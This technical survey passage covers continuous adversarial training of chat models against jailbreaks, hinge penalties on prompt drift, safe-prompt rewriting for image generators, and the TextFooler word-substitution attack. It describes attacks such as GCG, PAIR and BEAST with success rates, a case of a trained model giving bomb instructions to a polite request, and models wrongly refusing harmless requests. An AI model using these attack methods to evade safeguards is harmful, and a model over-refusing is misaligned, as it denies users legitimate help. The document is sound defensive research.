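A norm ball can limit changes to a prompt during training as well as during use. In adversarial training, a program searches the ball around each training prompt for the change that makes the model behave worst, then trains the model to answer properly anyway. When the changes are vectors added to the token embeddings, researchers call this continuous adversarial training. Increasing the ball's radius usually makes the model harder to attack but less useful.

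### Training against the worst point in the ball

The objective has one optimisation inside another:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in the ball of L(θ, X0 + δ, y) ]

The inner loop is the PGD search described earlier, with the model's weights θ held fixed. The outer loop changes the weights to lower the loss at the point the search found. The program repeats both loops for every batch of examples, because changing the weights also changes the model's weak points.

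Xhonneux and colleagues applied the method to chat models in 2024 to protect them from jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's safety training. An earlier method, R2D2, trained on real text from the GCG attack. Each attack took five GCG steps, or about 2,570 passes through the model, while a complete ten-step search in the embeddings takes 20 passes. One weight update took about 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with the new method.

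They proposed two versions. In CAT, each safety example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a safe answer, which is always "Sorry, I can't do that." The inner loop looks for the perturbation that makes the harmful answer most likely. The outer loop then minimises

−0.5·log p(safe answer | X0 + δ) + 0.5·log p(harmful answer | X0 + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary prompt)

The last term uses ordinary conversations without perturbations to keep the model helpful. The training data contain seven such conversations for each harmful request. The middle term can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely, and in early experiments it tended to dominate, so models stopped answering harmless requests too. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on it.

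CAPO does not need ordinary conversations for training. It takes the trained model's odds of the safe answer over the harmful one under attack and divides them by the original model's odds on the unperturbed prompt. If h is the logarithm of this ratio, the loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, where the odds under attack are about 7.4 times the original odds. The loss rises again above that ratio, which helps to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

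The table gives some of the results. PAIR is an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The attack rates come from 40 harmful requests, and the fourth column comes from 40 harmless ones, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". Each prompt therefore counts for 2.5 percentage points.

| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered | MMLU |
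| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3-mini, original | 25% | 40% | 97.5% | 69.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 40% | 65% | 67.3 |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 90% | 67.2 |
| Gemma-2B, original | 70% | 27.5% | 100% | 38.9 |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 15% | 100% | 38.3 |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 12.5% | 100% | 37.5 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 87.5% | 90% | 100% | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 77.5% | 100% | 50.7 |
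| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 0% | 60% | 42.5% | 61.7 |

The perturbations are essential. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO's loss but no perturbations, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points.

### The same answer everywhere in the ball

Adversarial training assumes that the right answer is the same at every point in the ball, so for a harmful request, everything within the radius should be refused. The radius must be large enough to cover real rewordings of the request but small enough to exclude harmless questions. Suppose that one rewording of a harmful request lies 0.5 away from it, and a harmless question lies 0.3 away in another direction. Any radius that includes the rewording also includes the harmless question, so no radius is right for this request.

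In token embedding space, the ball around a prompt almost never contains rewordings of it. Every point in the ball has the same number of token embeddings as the prompt, so rewordings with more or fewer tokens are outside it at any radius, as are attacks like GCG that append tokens. A rewording that swaps a single word is inside only if the distance between the old and new embeddings is within the radius. At a relative radius of 0.05, that distance can be at most 5% of the mean embedding norm.

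CAT's success against GCG must therefore come from generalisation beyond the ball, and this generalisation is uneven. Xhonneux and colleagues found that CAT cut the success rate of politely rephrased harmful requests ("Could you please ...") from 42.5% to 15% on Mistral. But PAIR's rewritten requests still worked 77.5% of the time on Mistral, and CAT didn't reduce their success on Phi-3-mini at all. An attacker who can write embeddings directly can also leave the ball. When the researchers removed the limit on the perturbation, the attack drove its loss to zero on every model, including the ones they had trained to resist it.

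If the ball is too large, the model learns to refuse inputs that deserve an answer or to ignore differences that matter. This is harder to demonstrate at the published radii. When two prompts differ in one token, their balls overlap at a relative radius of 0.05 only if the embeddings of the differing tokens are less than a tenth of the mean embedding length apart. The ball around a harmful request will therefore rarely contain the embeddings of a harmless text.

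The ball may well contain points that the model treats as a different request, as Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts and TSA's edits suggest. Nobody can read such a point to decide how the model should answer it. Training gives it the label of the nearest text, and what the model learns from it can affect its answers to real prompts.

Refusals of harmless requests fit this account, but they could also come from the wording of the training data, where the harmful requests are mostly commands. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also explained how to build a bomb when asked politely. R2D2 doesn't use an embedding ball, yet it refused more harmless requests than any other model tested. With the chat template on, it also refused 308 of 5,700 MMLU questions, compared with 217 for Zephyr after CAT and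 at most 20 for the other models.

The Phi-3-mini results are only weak evidence that a larger radius makes a model less useful. The appendix lists a radius of 0.3 for CAT, which left the model answering 65% of harmless requests, and 0.05 for CAPO, which left it answering 90%. But CAT and CAPO differ in much more than their radii, and Gemma answered all the harmless requests after CAT with the same listed radius of 0.3.

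Research on image classifiers had already shown that a norm ball can be too large. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports finding invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that the correct answer changes but the model's answer doesn't, inside the balls used to train robust classifiers. It advises choosing radii carefully. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) found such examples even where the classifier's answer was proven constant. If the ball is large enough to include images with a different correct answer, that proof guarantees that the classifier gets them wrong. The 2020 paper argues that robustness to large perturbations necessarily causes such errors when the norm doesn't match human perception.

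### What a larger radius does in theory

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, ask why perturbing embeddings should protect a model against attacks made of real text. They analyse a much simpler model, a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear steps, which solves linear regression problems from worked examples in its prompt. They prove that its error under attack is at most of the order of

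(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. Here N is the number of examples in the prompt, M the number that the attacker may change, and ρ the distance that each may move. The σ_i are the singular values of the embedding table, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs along each of its main directions, and σ_min is the smallest. The training radius ε appears only in the denominator, so a larger radius lowers this bound.

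The cost of a larger radius becomes visible in their formula for the trained model's predictions. If the prompt contains many examples and the k input variables are independent with variance 1, the formula simplifies. Along each main direction, the model's prediction is the correct one multiplied by

σ² / (σ² + kε²)

For two input variables (k = 2), this factor takes the following values:

| Singular value σ | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
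| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.005 |
| 1.05 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.67 |

With a fixed embedding table, every factor approaches zero as the radius grows, and the model ends up answering zero to every question. No attack can change that answer, but it's useless, much like a chat model that refuses everything. (Training could avoid this by making the embeddings longer, the same loophole that Miyato and colleagues closed with normalisation.)

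The damage begins in the directions with small singular values. Suppose an embedding table has singular values of 0.1 and 2. Raising the radius from 0.02 to 0.1 cuts the factor in the weaker direction from 0.93 to 0.33. If both singular values were 1.05, it would fall only from 0.999 to 0.98. Fu and Wang's improved method, ER-CAT, pushes the values together in this way by adding a penalty to CAT's loss:

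β · Σ(σ_i − mean σ)²

The stated motivation for the penalty is the bound, which improves when the largest singular values shrink and the smallest grow. The shrinking factor gives a more direct reason to expect ER-CAT to be less sensitive to the radius.

### Radii from 0 to 0.1 on two chat models

Fu and Wang tested this on Vicuna-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with radii of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.1. They attacked each model with GCG and BEAST, which both append tokens. They measured usefulness by a length-corrected win rate, the share of answers that a judge model rates above those of an older OpenAI model.

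On Vicuna, CAT and ER-CAT resisted the attacks about equally well as the radius grew, but CAT's win rate fell rapidly. On Qwen, CAT's results depended strongly on the radius and ER-CAT's less so, and above 0.02 ER-CAT was usually harder to attack. Fu and Wang call these results preliminary and present them as curves. They give exact figures for a radius of 0.05, which they used in their main experiments:

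| Model | Win rate | GCG success | BEAST success | PAIR success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B, original | 76.9% | 84.6% | 81.8% | 64.4% |
| Vicuna-7B, CAT | 36.7% | 12.6% | 14.4% | 7.8% |
| Vicuna-7B, ER-CAT | 65.1% | 16.4% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 91.1% | 71.2% | 71.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CAT | 77.1% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ER-CAT | 74.1% | 16.8% | 15.4% | 13.6% |

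ER-CAT kept far more of Vicuna's usefulness than CAT did and was slightly less robust, though the PAIR attack succeeded twice as often against it. On Qwen, it gained some robustness but lost three points of win rate. On Llama 3.1-8B, however, it reduced the win rate to 29.7%, compared with 45.7% for CAT.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the penalty, because ER-CAT also gives the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.5 in CAT, and a lower weight could preserve usefulness by itself. The published comparison doesn't include a run with a weight of 0.1 and no penalty, which would separate the two effects. Fu and Wang varied β from 0.2 to 1.0 and found no clear trend in win rates or attack success. They suggest that the optimiser rescales the gradients and so cancels most of the change in β. The same result would appear if the penalty did very little, and they note that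 it may not have reduced the spread of the singular values enough.

Adversarial training seems to reduce usefulness much more on these win rates than on MMLU. CAT lowered Mistral's MMLU score by less than four points in Xhonneux and colleagues' experiments, but it cut a newer Mistral's win rate from 91.0% to 15.8% in Fu and Wang's. Both papers give the radius as 0.05, but Fu and Wang describe it as a plain length and don't mention scaling it by the embeddings, so the two balls may differ in size. The choice of test probably matters too. Xhonneux and colleagues warn that MMLU normally doesn't use the chat template, so a model can refuse most requests in a chat and still score well on it.

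Their radius sweep is difficult to interpret because the main text and the appendix give opposite directions for the trade-off. They trained seven versions of Gemma with CAPO, using various values of β and radii from 0.00125 to 0.3. In the main text, they report that larger radii gave more robustness and less usefulness. In the appendix, they report that as the radius rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, MMLU accuracy climbed from 0 to about 39%, while the GCG attacker's loss, which is higher for a more robust model, dropped from 14.9 to nearly 0. In a related test, robustness to embedding attacks correlated almost perfectly with robustness to GCG (r = 0.99), but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that this test covered only four models.

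### What the radius did to GPT-2

Elimadi ran a cleaner sweep, on a much smaller model and without any refusals. He trained copies of GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens of web text in the same order. The training loss was a weighted average of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack. The model always had to predict the next token of the original text, so the constant-answer assumption applied to every training passage.

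Two tests measured what the models could still do. In the first, a model has to rank "Mary" above "John" as the next word in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". In the second, called Greater-Than, it completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1732 to 17". The score is the probability it gives to years after 32 minus the probability of the rest.

| Relative radius | Weight of the adversarial loss | Rise in loss under attack | Accuracy on names | Greater-Than score |
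| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0 | 1.642 | 99.6% | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.655 | 99.4% | 0.609 |
| 0.075 | 0.2 | 0.556 | 99.4% | 0.584 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.495 | 99.5% | 0.554 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.494 | 99.5% | 0.559 |
| 0.075 | 0.5 | 0.413 | 99.4% | 0.500 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.362 | 99.4% | 0.442 |

At both weights, each increase in radius made the model more robust and lowered its Greater-Than score, but barely changed its accuracy on names. A test of usefulness can therefore miss the decline if it measures the wrong skill. The tasks might differ because Greater-Than requires finer distinctions between tokens. If the embeddings of "32" and "35" are close together, training the model to ignore small changes in embeddings could make it harder for the model to tell the two numbers apart, whereas "Mary" and "John" may be further apart. Elimadi didn't test this explanation.

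Radius and weight also seem partly interchangeable. A radius of 0.10 with a weight of 0.2 gave almost the same robustness and the same Greater-Than score as a radius of 0.05 with a weight of 0.5. This makes the difference in weights between CAT and ER-CAT more of a concern, because lowering the weight can have much the same effect as using a smaller radius.

### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the ball alone and change how much each training example counts. Ordinary adversarial training averages the losses in a batch, so a few prompts that remain easy to attack have little influence. Their method, WARDEN, weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/t). For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, t = 10 gives weights of 45% and 55%, close to a plain average, while t = 1 gives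 12% and 88%. WARDEN either learns t along with the model or recalculates it for every batch. (The paper also has a radius ε, but it limits how far the weights may depart from equal ones and has nothing to do with embeddings.)

The table shows the effect of adding WARDEN to existing methods. Attack success is the average over four kinds of attack, and the last column uses Xhonneux and colleagues' 40 harmless requests.

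| Model and base method | How WARDEN sets t | Attack success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 44.1% → 20.6% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recalculated | 22.6% → 12.1% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | Learned | 7.5% → 3.9% | 90% → 100% |
| Llama 3-8B, CAT | Recalculated | 6.3% → 4.5% | 100% → 100% |
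| Llama 3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.3% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Llama 3-8B, MixAT | Learned | 3.1% → 1.3% | 90% → 100% |

Attack success fell in all six cases, but in two of them the model began to refuse a large share of harmless requests, even though the radius hadn't changed. A carefully chosen radius therefore doesn't prevent over-refusal if another setting makes the training more aggressive. This may happen because some of the hardest examples are harmful requests that resemble harmless ones, and giving them extra weight trains the model to refuse both.

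Small differences in the last column mean little. Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3 trained with plain CAT, a published one and one they trained themselves with the public code. These answered 85% and 100% of the harmless requests, so a gap of six prompts out of 40 can arise without any change of method. The falls to 65% and 47.5% are considerably larger.

WARDEN also does not address rewordings outside the ball, because it only reweights the examples that the base method supplies. MixAT addresses them more directly by training on real adversarial text, including paraphrases, as well as on perturbed embeddings. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of the published Zephyr models, the average attack success rate was 1.25% with MixAT and 5% with CAT, and both models answered 97.5% of the harmless requests. At least on this model, adding real rewordings to the training data improved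 robustness without increasing refusals.

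## Penalising drift and finding the nearest safe prompt

A norm ball or cone constraint allows any edit inside a fixed boundary without penalty and rejects any edit outside it. An alternative is to penalise distance from the original prompt, so that the search can move a prompt any distance if the gain on the task outweighs the penalty.

### Distance as a cost

The general form is

minimise task loss + λ · drift

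where drift measures how far the prompt has moved from the original and λ, a positive number, sets the price of moving. Khashabi and colleagues trained their disguised soft prompts with an objective of this form. A penalty needs no projection step, but it doesn't guarantee that the prompt ends up within any particular distance.

A plain penalty applies to even the smallest change. A hinge penalty is zero within a radius ε and grows only with the excess:

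λ · max(0, distance − ε)

Suppose a prompt can move along a single line, and the task loss at distance r from the original is (b − r)², so b is the best distance for the task alone. With ε = 0.5, a plain penalty λ·r and a hinge penalty lead to these final distances:

| Best distance for the task, b | λ | Final distance, plain penalty | Final distance, hinge penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
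| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the best point is 0.4 away, within the radius of 0.5, the plain penalty still pulls the prompt back towards the original. When the best point is 1 away, a hinge penalty with a small λ leaves the prompt at 0.8, outside the radius. When λ is 1 or more, the hinge holds the prompt at exactly 0.5, as a hard projection would, whereas a plain penalty with λ = 2 keeps it at the original.

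The λ at which the hinge starts to hold depends on how steeply the task loss falls at the edge, which is rarely known in advance. One can instead fix a distance budget and adjust λ during the search:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (distance − budget))

The penalty weight λ rises while the prompt is over its distance budget and falls while it is under. With b = 1, a plain penalty, a budget of 0.5 and η = 1, the prompt goes to distance 1 at λ = 0, so λ rises to 0.5 and the distance drops to 0.75. The next update gives λ = 0.75 and a distance of 0.625, and the values converge to λ = 1 and a distance of 0.5. With b = 0.4, the prompt never exceeds its budget and λ stays at 0.

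A λ that adjusts in this way is called a Lagrange multiplier. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, compared fixed and adjustable λ on a constraint with a 70% target. Every fixed λ in its sweep either violated the constraint or overshot the target and lost accuracy, while the adjustable multiplier hit the target for a broad range of η.

### Learned instructions for a recommender

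The clearest evidence that a drift penalty is useful comes from product recommendation. In *Learning Robust Personalized Prompts for LLM-Driven Sequential Recommendation*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1-8B a user's history of films, games or musicians and a list of 20 candidates, and asked it to predict which one the user would choose next. Their method, LRPRec, replaces the written instruction with 38 trainable vectors, which start at the embeddings of the instruction's tokens. They first fine-tuned the model on the recommendation task, then froze it and trained the vectors.

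If p_i is a trained vector and a_i its starting point, the penalty is

0.1 · average of max(0, ‖p_i − a_i‖ − 0.5)

with separate averages for the 12 vectors that describe the setting and the 26 that describe the task, added together. Zheng and colleagues call the radius of 0.5 a trust region, in the loose sense of the term.

A reply is valid if it names one of the 20 candidates. The table gives the share of all replies that were valid, then the share of all replies that named the right item.

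| Version | MovieLens (films) | Steam (games) | LastFM (musicians) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LRPRec | 100%, 49.5% | 100%, 54.1% | 100%, 50.2% |
| Without the drift penalty | 96.5%, 45.6% | 97.1%, 50.5% | 96.2%, 46.5% |
| Handwritten instruction only | 97.1%, 44.6% | 99.4%, 50.3% | 100%, 45.9% |
| Vectors with a random start | 52.0%, 4.6% | 56.7%, 5.2% | 53.3%, 4.1% |

On Steam and LastFM, the vectors trained without a penalty produced more invalid replies than the handwritten instruction did. Training had apparently moved them to places where the model sometimes failed to follow the instruction. The effect is small, at 3 to 4% of replies, and at least half of the lost accuracy comes from valid replies that name the wrong item, which could be ordinary overfitting.

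Zheng and colleagues also tracked the vectors during training. Without the penalty, their average distance from the start passed 0.5 around the fourth or fifth of ten passes over the data, and the share of valid replies began to fall at the same time. They conclude that 0.5 is a critical threshold beyond which the model can't interpret the prompt. Their own sweep suggests a more gradual limit: results were stable for radii from 0.3 to 0.7 and declined only beyond 1.0. (TSA's usual single step on the same base model stays well inside this range.)

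The role of the radius is harder to judge because LRPRec also adds a vector, computed from the user's history, to all 38 instruction vectors, and the penalty doesn't cover it. Zheng and colleagues argue that this vector needs no limit because it comes from the model's own internal states. But a trained layer converts those states into the vector, and nothing in the objective stops this layer from shifting every instruction vector far outside the radius. Whatever shift occurred left every reply valid, but the paper doesn't report its size.

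The penalty's weight also has an odd effect. Weights from 0.05 to 0.2 worked well, but 0.5 and 1.0 made recommendations much worse. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a heavy penalty leaving the vectors too little freedom to learn. But a hinge penalty is zero inside the radius at any weight, so a heavier one should hold the vectors at the edge, as in the worked example, and they still perform well there. The damage more likely comes from the optimiser, for instance from steps that overshoot the edge in both directions.

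A random start does not always fail. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026), a soft prompt was trained from a random initialisation to make one model imitate another on mathematics problems. The prompt closed 2% of the gap between the two models before training, 78% after 40 updates and 86.8% when finished.

The same paper gives more evidence that a vector's nearest token is a poor guide to what the vector does. In soft prompts for six models, 84 to 100% of the vectors were still nearest to the token they started from. The mathematics prompt mainly made the model check its intermediate results, but written instructions to do the same, placed at the same position, closed at most 2.1% of the gap. Similarly, LRPRec's valid replies show that the model can use the trained vectors, but they don't show that the vectors still express the original instruction.

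### Limiting the change in the answer

Another approach reverses the constraint, making the change as large as possible while limiting its effect on the answer. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, do this to train models that cope better with rewordings. They began with an experiment on RobustAlpaca, a set of 100 user requests with ten paraphrases each, running every version through Llama 2-13B and comparing the vectors at the 20th layer. The paraphrase with the worst answer tended to be unusually far from the original, and distance had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the loss in quality. The link is real but weak, so distance alone would be a poor way to find paraphrases that produce bad answers.

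Their method, Latent Adversarial Paraphrasing (LAP), adds a perturbation δ to the vectors inside the model, as a stand-in for a paraphrase that nobody has to write. The inner loop solves

maximise ‖δ‖ subject to |J(δ) − J(0)| ≤ ϵ

where J is the model's loss on a reference answer to the request. The perturbation may be of any length as long as the reference answer stays about equally likely. An outer loop then trains the model to give that answer despite the perturbation. In terms of the meanings of "same meaning" set out at the start, LAP replaces closeness with having the same correct answer. This is looser than it sounds, since "What is the capital of France?" and "Which city has the Louvre?" also share an answer.

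There is no simple projection onto a limit of this kind, so Fu and Barez use an adjustable multiplier:

log λ ← log λ + α · λ · (J(δ) − J(0) − ϵ)

Using log λ keeps λ positive. If the perturbation raises the loss by more than ϵ, λ increases and the next steps put more weight on restoring the answer.

In their plots of eight such steps on Llama 3-8B, λ rose for ϵ = 0.01 and fell for ϵ = 0.10, as intended. But it stayed between about 0.096 and 0.104, and the perturbation grew at much the same rate whatever the value of ϵ. The number of steps therefore probably limited the perturbation more than the constraint did. The perturbation's length stayed below about 0.35, whereas the real paraphrases in the earlier experiment were 10 to 35 apart. Those distances come from a different model, so the scales may not match, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on whether the perturbations resemble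 paraphrases.

A judge model estimates the probability that the answer to each version of a request beats GPT-4's answer. The main measure, the worst-case win rate, takes the lowest probability for each request and averages these across requests.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Perturbations with limited length | LAP | Best of the other methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3-8B | 1.44% | 2.04% | 1.99% | 3.09% |
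| Mistral-7B | 0.01% | 1.38% | 1.59% | 1.85% |
| Llama 2-13B (40 requests) | 0.04% | 2.50% | 4.01% | 2.50% |

LAP improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 to 4 percentage points. It was about level with norm-ball training on two models and ahead on the third, which had the fewest test requests. Its average win rate across all phrasings was higher than that of norm-ball training on all three models, by up to two points.

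When Fu and Barez fixed λ at 0, which removes the limit on the answer's loss, the worst-case win rate on Llama 3-8B fell from the full method's 4.98% to 1.56%. This suggests that the limit matters. However, the full method scored 1.99% in the main comparison, on what appears to be the same model and benchmark, so differences of about three points may be partly noise.

### Searching for the nearest safe prompt

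Safety systems can also minimise distance by looking for the safe prompt most similar to an unsafe one. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to text-to-image models. It defines a prompt's risk as the average unsafety score, from 0 to 1, of the images that the unmodified generator makes from it. A prompt is safe if its risk is at most a threshold τ. Safe prompts should stay unchanged. For an unsafe prompt, the ideal replacement is the safe prompt whose sentence-encoder vector is at the smallest angle from the original's.

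This is a projection onto a set of texts, and nobody can compute it exactly, because checking whether one candidate is in the set would take many generated images. SPOT approximates it:

1. A language model proposes 16 rewrites of the prompt, with instructions to change only the unsafe parts.
2. The same model estimates from the text alone how unsafe each candidate is. It must choose between "safe" and "unsafe", and the score is the probability of "unsafe" as a share of the two.
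3. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest value of: angle from the original + 20 · max(0, score − τ).
4. If the score is still above τ, the program generates further rewrites from this candidate, for up to three rounds. It always measures the angle from the original prompt, so small steps can't add up unnoticed.
5. The generator makes an image, and a separate safety model scores it. If the score is above τ, the whole procedure starts again.

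The third step applies a hinge penalty to risk instead of distance. With the default τ of 0.05, suppose one rewrite is 0.2 radians from the original (a cosine of 0.98) and has a risk score of 0.15. Its total is 0.2 + 20 · (0.15 − 0.05) = 2.2. Another rewrite is 0.9 radians away (a cosine of 0.62) and has a risk score of 0.04, so its total is 0.9. The second rewrite is chosen because its total is lower, even though it is much less similar to the original. No angle can exceed π, so a rewrite with a risk score above about 0.21 has a higher total than any rewrite that meets the threshold, even one on an unrelated subject.

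The image check is necessary because text scores only roughly predict which images will pass. When Lee and colleagues generated images from 1,000 unsafe prompts without rewriting them, 4.4% of the images passed. Nine of the ten prompts with the lowest text scores passed, but only 41 of the lowest 200 did.

A true projection would also leave its own output unchanged, since the output is already in the safe set. When Lee and colleagues ran SPOT again on its rewritten prompts, 78% stayed the same, and a further run left 91% unchanged.

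### What a safe rewrite can preserve

Lee and colleagues prove a limit on how little a safety system can change. Their measure is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For any prompt,

new risk ≥ old risk − total variation between the new and old images

Lowering the average risk of a prompt's images from 0.60 to 0.05 requires a total variation distance of at least 0.55 between the original and new image distributions. This means the probability of some set of images must change by at least 55 percentage points. The bound holds for any unsafety score between 0 and 1, but it is only a minimum, so it doesn't rule out larger changes such as replacing every unsafe request with a picture of a sunset.

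An unsafe request therefore can't become safe without losing some of its meaning, so "preserved" has to be measured against something other than the original request. For these requests, Lee and colleagues compare the output with the images that the unmodified generator would make from the nearest safe prompt. An exact projection would match those images perfectly and keep the average risk at or below τ. But the match would be perfect even if the nearest safe prompt had little in common with the request, so this comparison doesn't measure how much of the request survives.

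The guarantee on average risk doesn't apply to SPOT's approximate search. The search checks one image per attempt, and 96.4% of prompts produced an image that passed within the permitted attempts. For the other 3.6%, SPOT returns the last image even though it failed the check.

The safety results are strong. The unsafe prompts come from CoProV2 and Unsafe Diffusion, and the harmless prompts are 3,000 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. FID measures how much generated images, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better. CLIPScore measures how well each image matches its caption.

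| Generator | Flagged images, CoProV2 | Flagged images, Unsafe Diffusion | FID, harmless prompts | CLIPScore, harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 51% → 4% | 52% → 4% | 32.34 → 32.46 | 33.42 → 33.36 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 51% → 5% | 55% → 4% | 32.78 → 32.85 | 34.95 → 34.92 |
| SDXL | 49% → 3% | 47% → 2% | 32.36 → 32.45 | 36.05 → 36.01 |

The fidelity scores come from harmless captions, 97.7% of which SPOT left unchanged. As with TSA's benign prompts, we can learn little from them about the unsafe prompts that the system does rewrite, for which Lee and colleagues give example images but no scores. They also find that safer competing methods tend to cause a larger shift on harmless captions. Their theorem requires change only where the original prompt is risky, so this trade-off isn't necessary, and SPOT itself has the lowest rates of flagged images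 and almost no shift.

Raising the threshold τ from 0.05 to 0.5 steadily increased the share of flagged images on CoProV2, while lower, stricter thresholds moved the prompts further from their originals. This is the trade-off for the requests that matter, though distance between embeddings is only a proxy for lost meaning.

The loss may be large, because the rewriting model's instructions require a bright, cheerful scene suitable for very young children and give this priority over the original atmosphere. The image checker also accepts only images that would suit a toddler's picture book. By that standard a funeral or a storm at sea may count as unsafe, so the 97.7% figure might not hold for sombre but harmless requests.

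In one published example, the original prompt describes xenophobic graffiti defacing a wall in a multicultural neighbourhood. After an attacker had garbled the wording, SPOT rewrote it as a vibrant mural that celebrates diversity. The rewrite keeps the wall and the neighbourhood but reverses the message, so an illustrator for an article on racism would not get a usable picture. Because the two descriptions share most of their content, a sentence encoder may well place them close together. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the distance only helps to limit drift, and that preserving the meaning may conflict with the threshold when the unsafe content is the point of the request.

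### Each prompt near its old position, but not near its old neighbours

Other safety methods for image generators retrain the text encoder that turns prompts into vectors, which can move the vectors of all prompts. To protect harmless prompts, many of these methods add a drift penalty, equal to 1 minus the average cosine between each prompt's new vector and its old one. Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that even with this penalty, retraining can badly distort the relations between prompts.

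Suppose three prompts have vectors of length 1 at 0, 10 and 22 degrees, so the middle one is closest to the first. Training moves them to −3, 13 and 19 degrees. Each still has a cosine of 0.9986 with its original vector, which would pass a very strict bound. But the middle prompt is now closest to the third, at 6 degrees, and is 16 degrees from the first.

Yousaf and colleagues measured this in DES, an earlier method that uses such a penalty. They computed the distances between all pairs of 400 harmless prompts before and after training, and the rank correlation between the two sets of distances was only 0.343. The prompts also moved closer together, and their average squared distance from their mean fell to 80% of its original value.

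DES barely worsened FID and CLIPScore, but it lowered accuracy on TIFA, a test that uses specific questions about each image, such as how many objects it contains and what colour they are. Overall accuracy fell from 76.3% to 71.6%, and accuracy on questions about food fell from 84.1% to 71.1%. Accuracy tended to fall more in question categories where the prompts had lost more of their spread (r = −0.86) or more of their old neighbours (r = −0.90).

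Their remedy, SAGE, adds two terms to DES. One is a hinge penalty on lost spread, max(0, old spread − new spread). The other rewards the encoder for keeping the pattern of similarities between each prompt and its 15 nearest neighbours. Attack success in the table is the average share of unsafe prompts, mostly adversarial ones, that still produced unsafe images.

| Version | Attack success | TIFA accuracy | CLIPScore | FID |
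| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.6% | 76.3% | 26.5 | 17.23 |
| DES | 1.0% | 71.6% | 25.5 | 16.23 |
| DES with the spread term | 1.1% | 74.5% | 26.2 | 15.74 |
| DES with the neighbour term | 1.7% | 76.0% | 26.2 | 15.99 |
| SAGE (both terms) | 1.2% | 75.4% | 26.4 | 15.93 |

Adding the terms restored most of the lost accuracy, so the distortion probably helped cause the loss. With SAGE, the rank correlation rises only to 0.649, yet TIFA accuracy is within a point of the original, so not all of the distortion reduced accuracy.

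Yousaf and colleagues explain that even harmless prompts can partly align with the unsafe concept, so preserving their original neighbourhoods too closely can partly restore the model's ability to generate unsafe images. SAGE computes the neighbour term after shifting the new vectors towards the concept "nudity". When the researchers left out this shift, average attack success rose from 1.1% to 4.3% in a smaller test, and from 2.8% to 14.0% for one of the attacks.

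## Similarity thresholds for reworded text, tested on human readers

When a program changes the words of a prompt instead of its embeddings, a cosine threshold can be used to reject a candidate text but not to adjust it until it meets the threshold. After a rejection, the program has to try another wording, and it fails if every wording that would serve its purpose scores below the threshold.

Researchers can test directly whether a similarity threshold preserves meaning by having people read the texts that pass it. Most of these tests involve programs that swap words to fool a text classifier, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. The classifiers are old, but newer attacks and defences still filter text in much the same way.

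### A word-substitution search

The classic example is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*. It needs only the probability that the classifier gives to each label, and it works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the classifier's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this fall, leaving out words such as "the" and "when".
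2. For the top word, look up the 50 nearest words in a set of word vectors adjusted to separate antonyms, and drop any below a minimum cosine.
3. Drop candidates that are a different part of speech.
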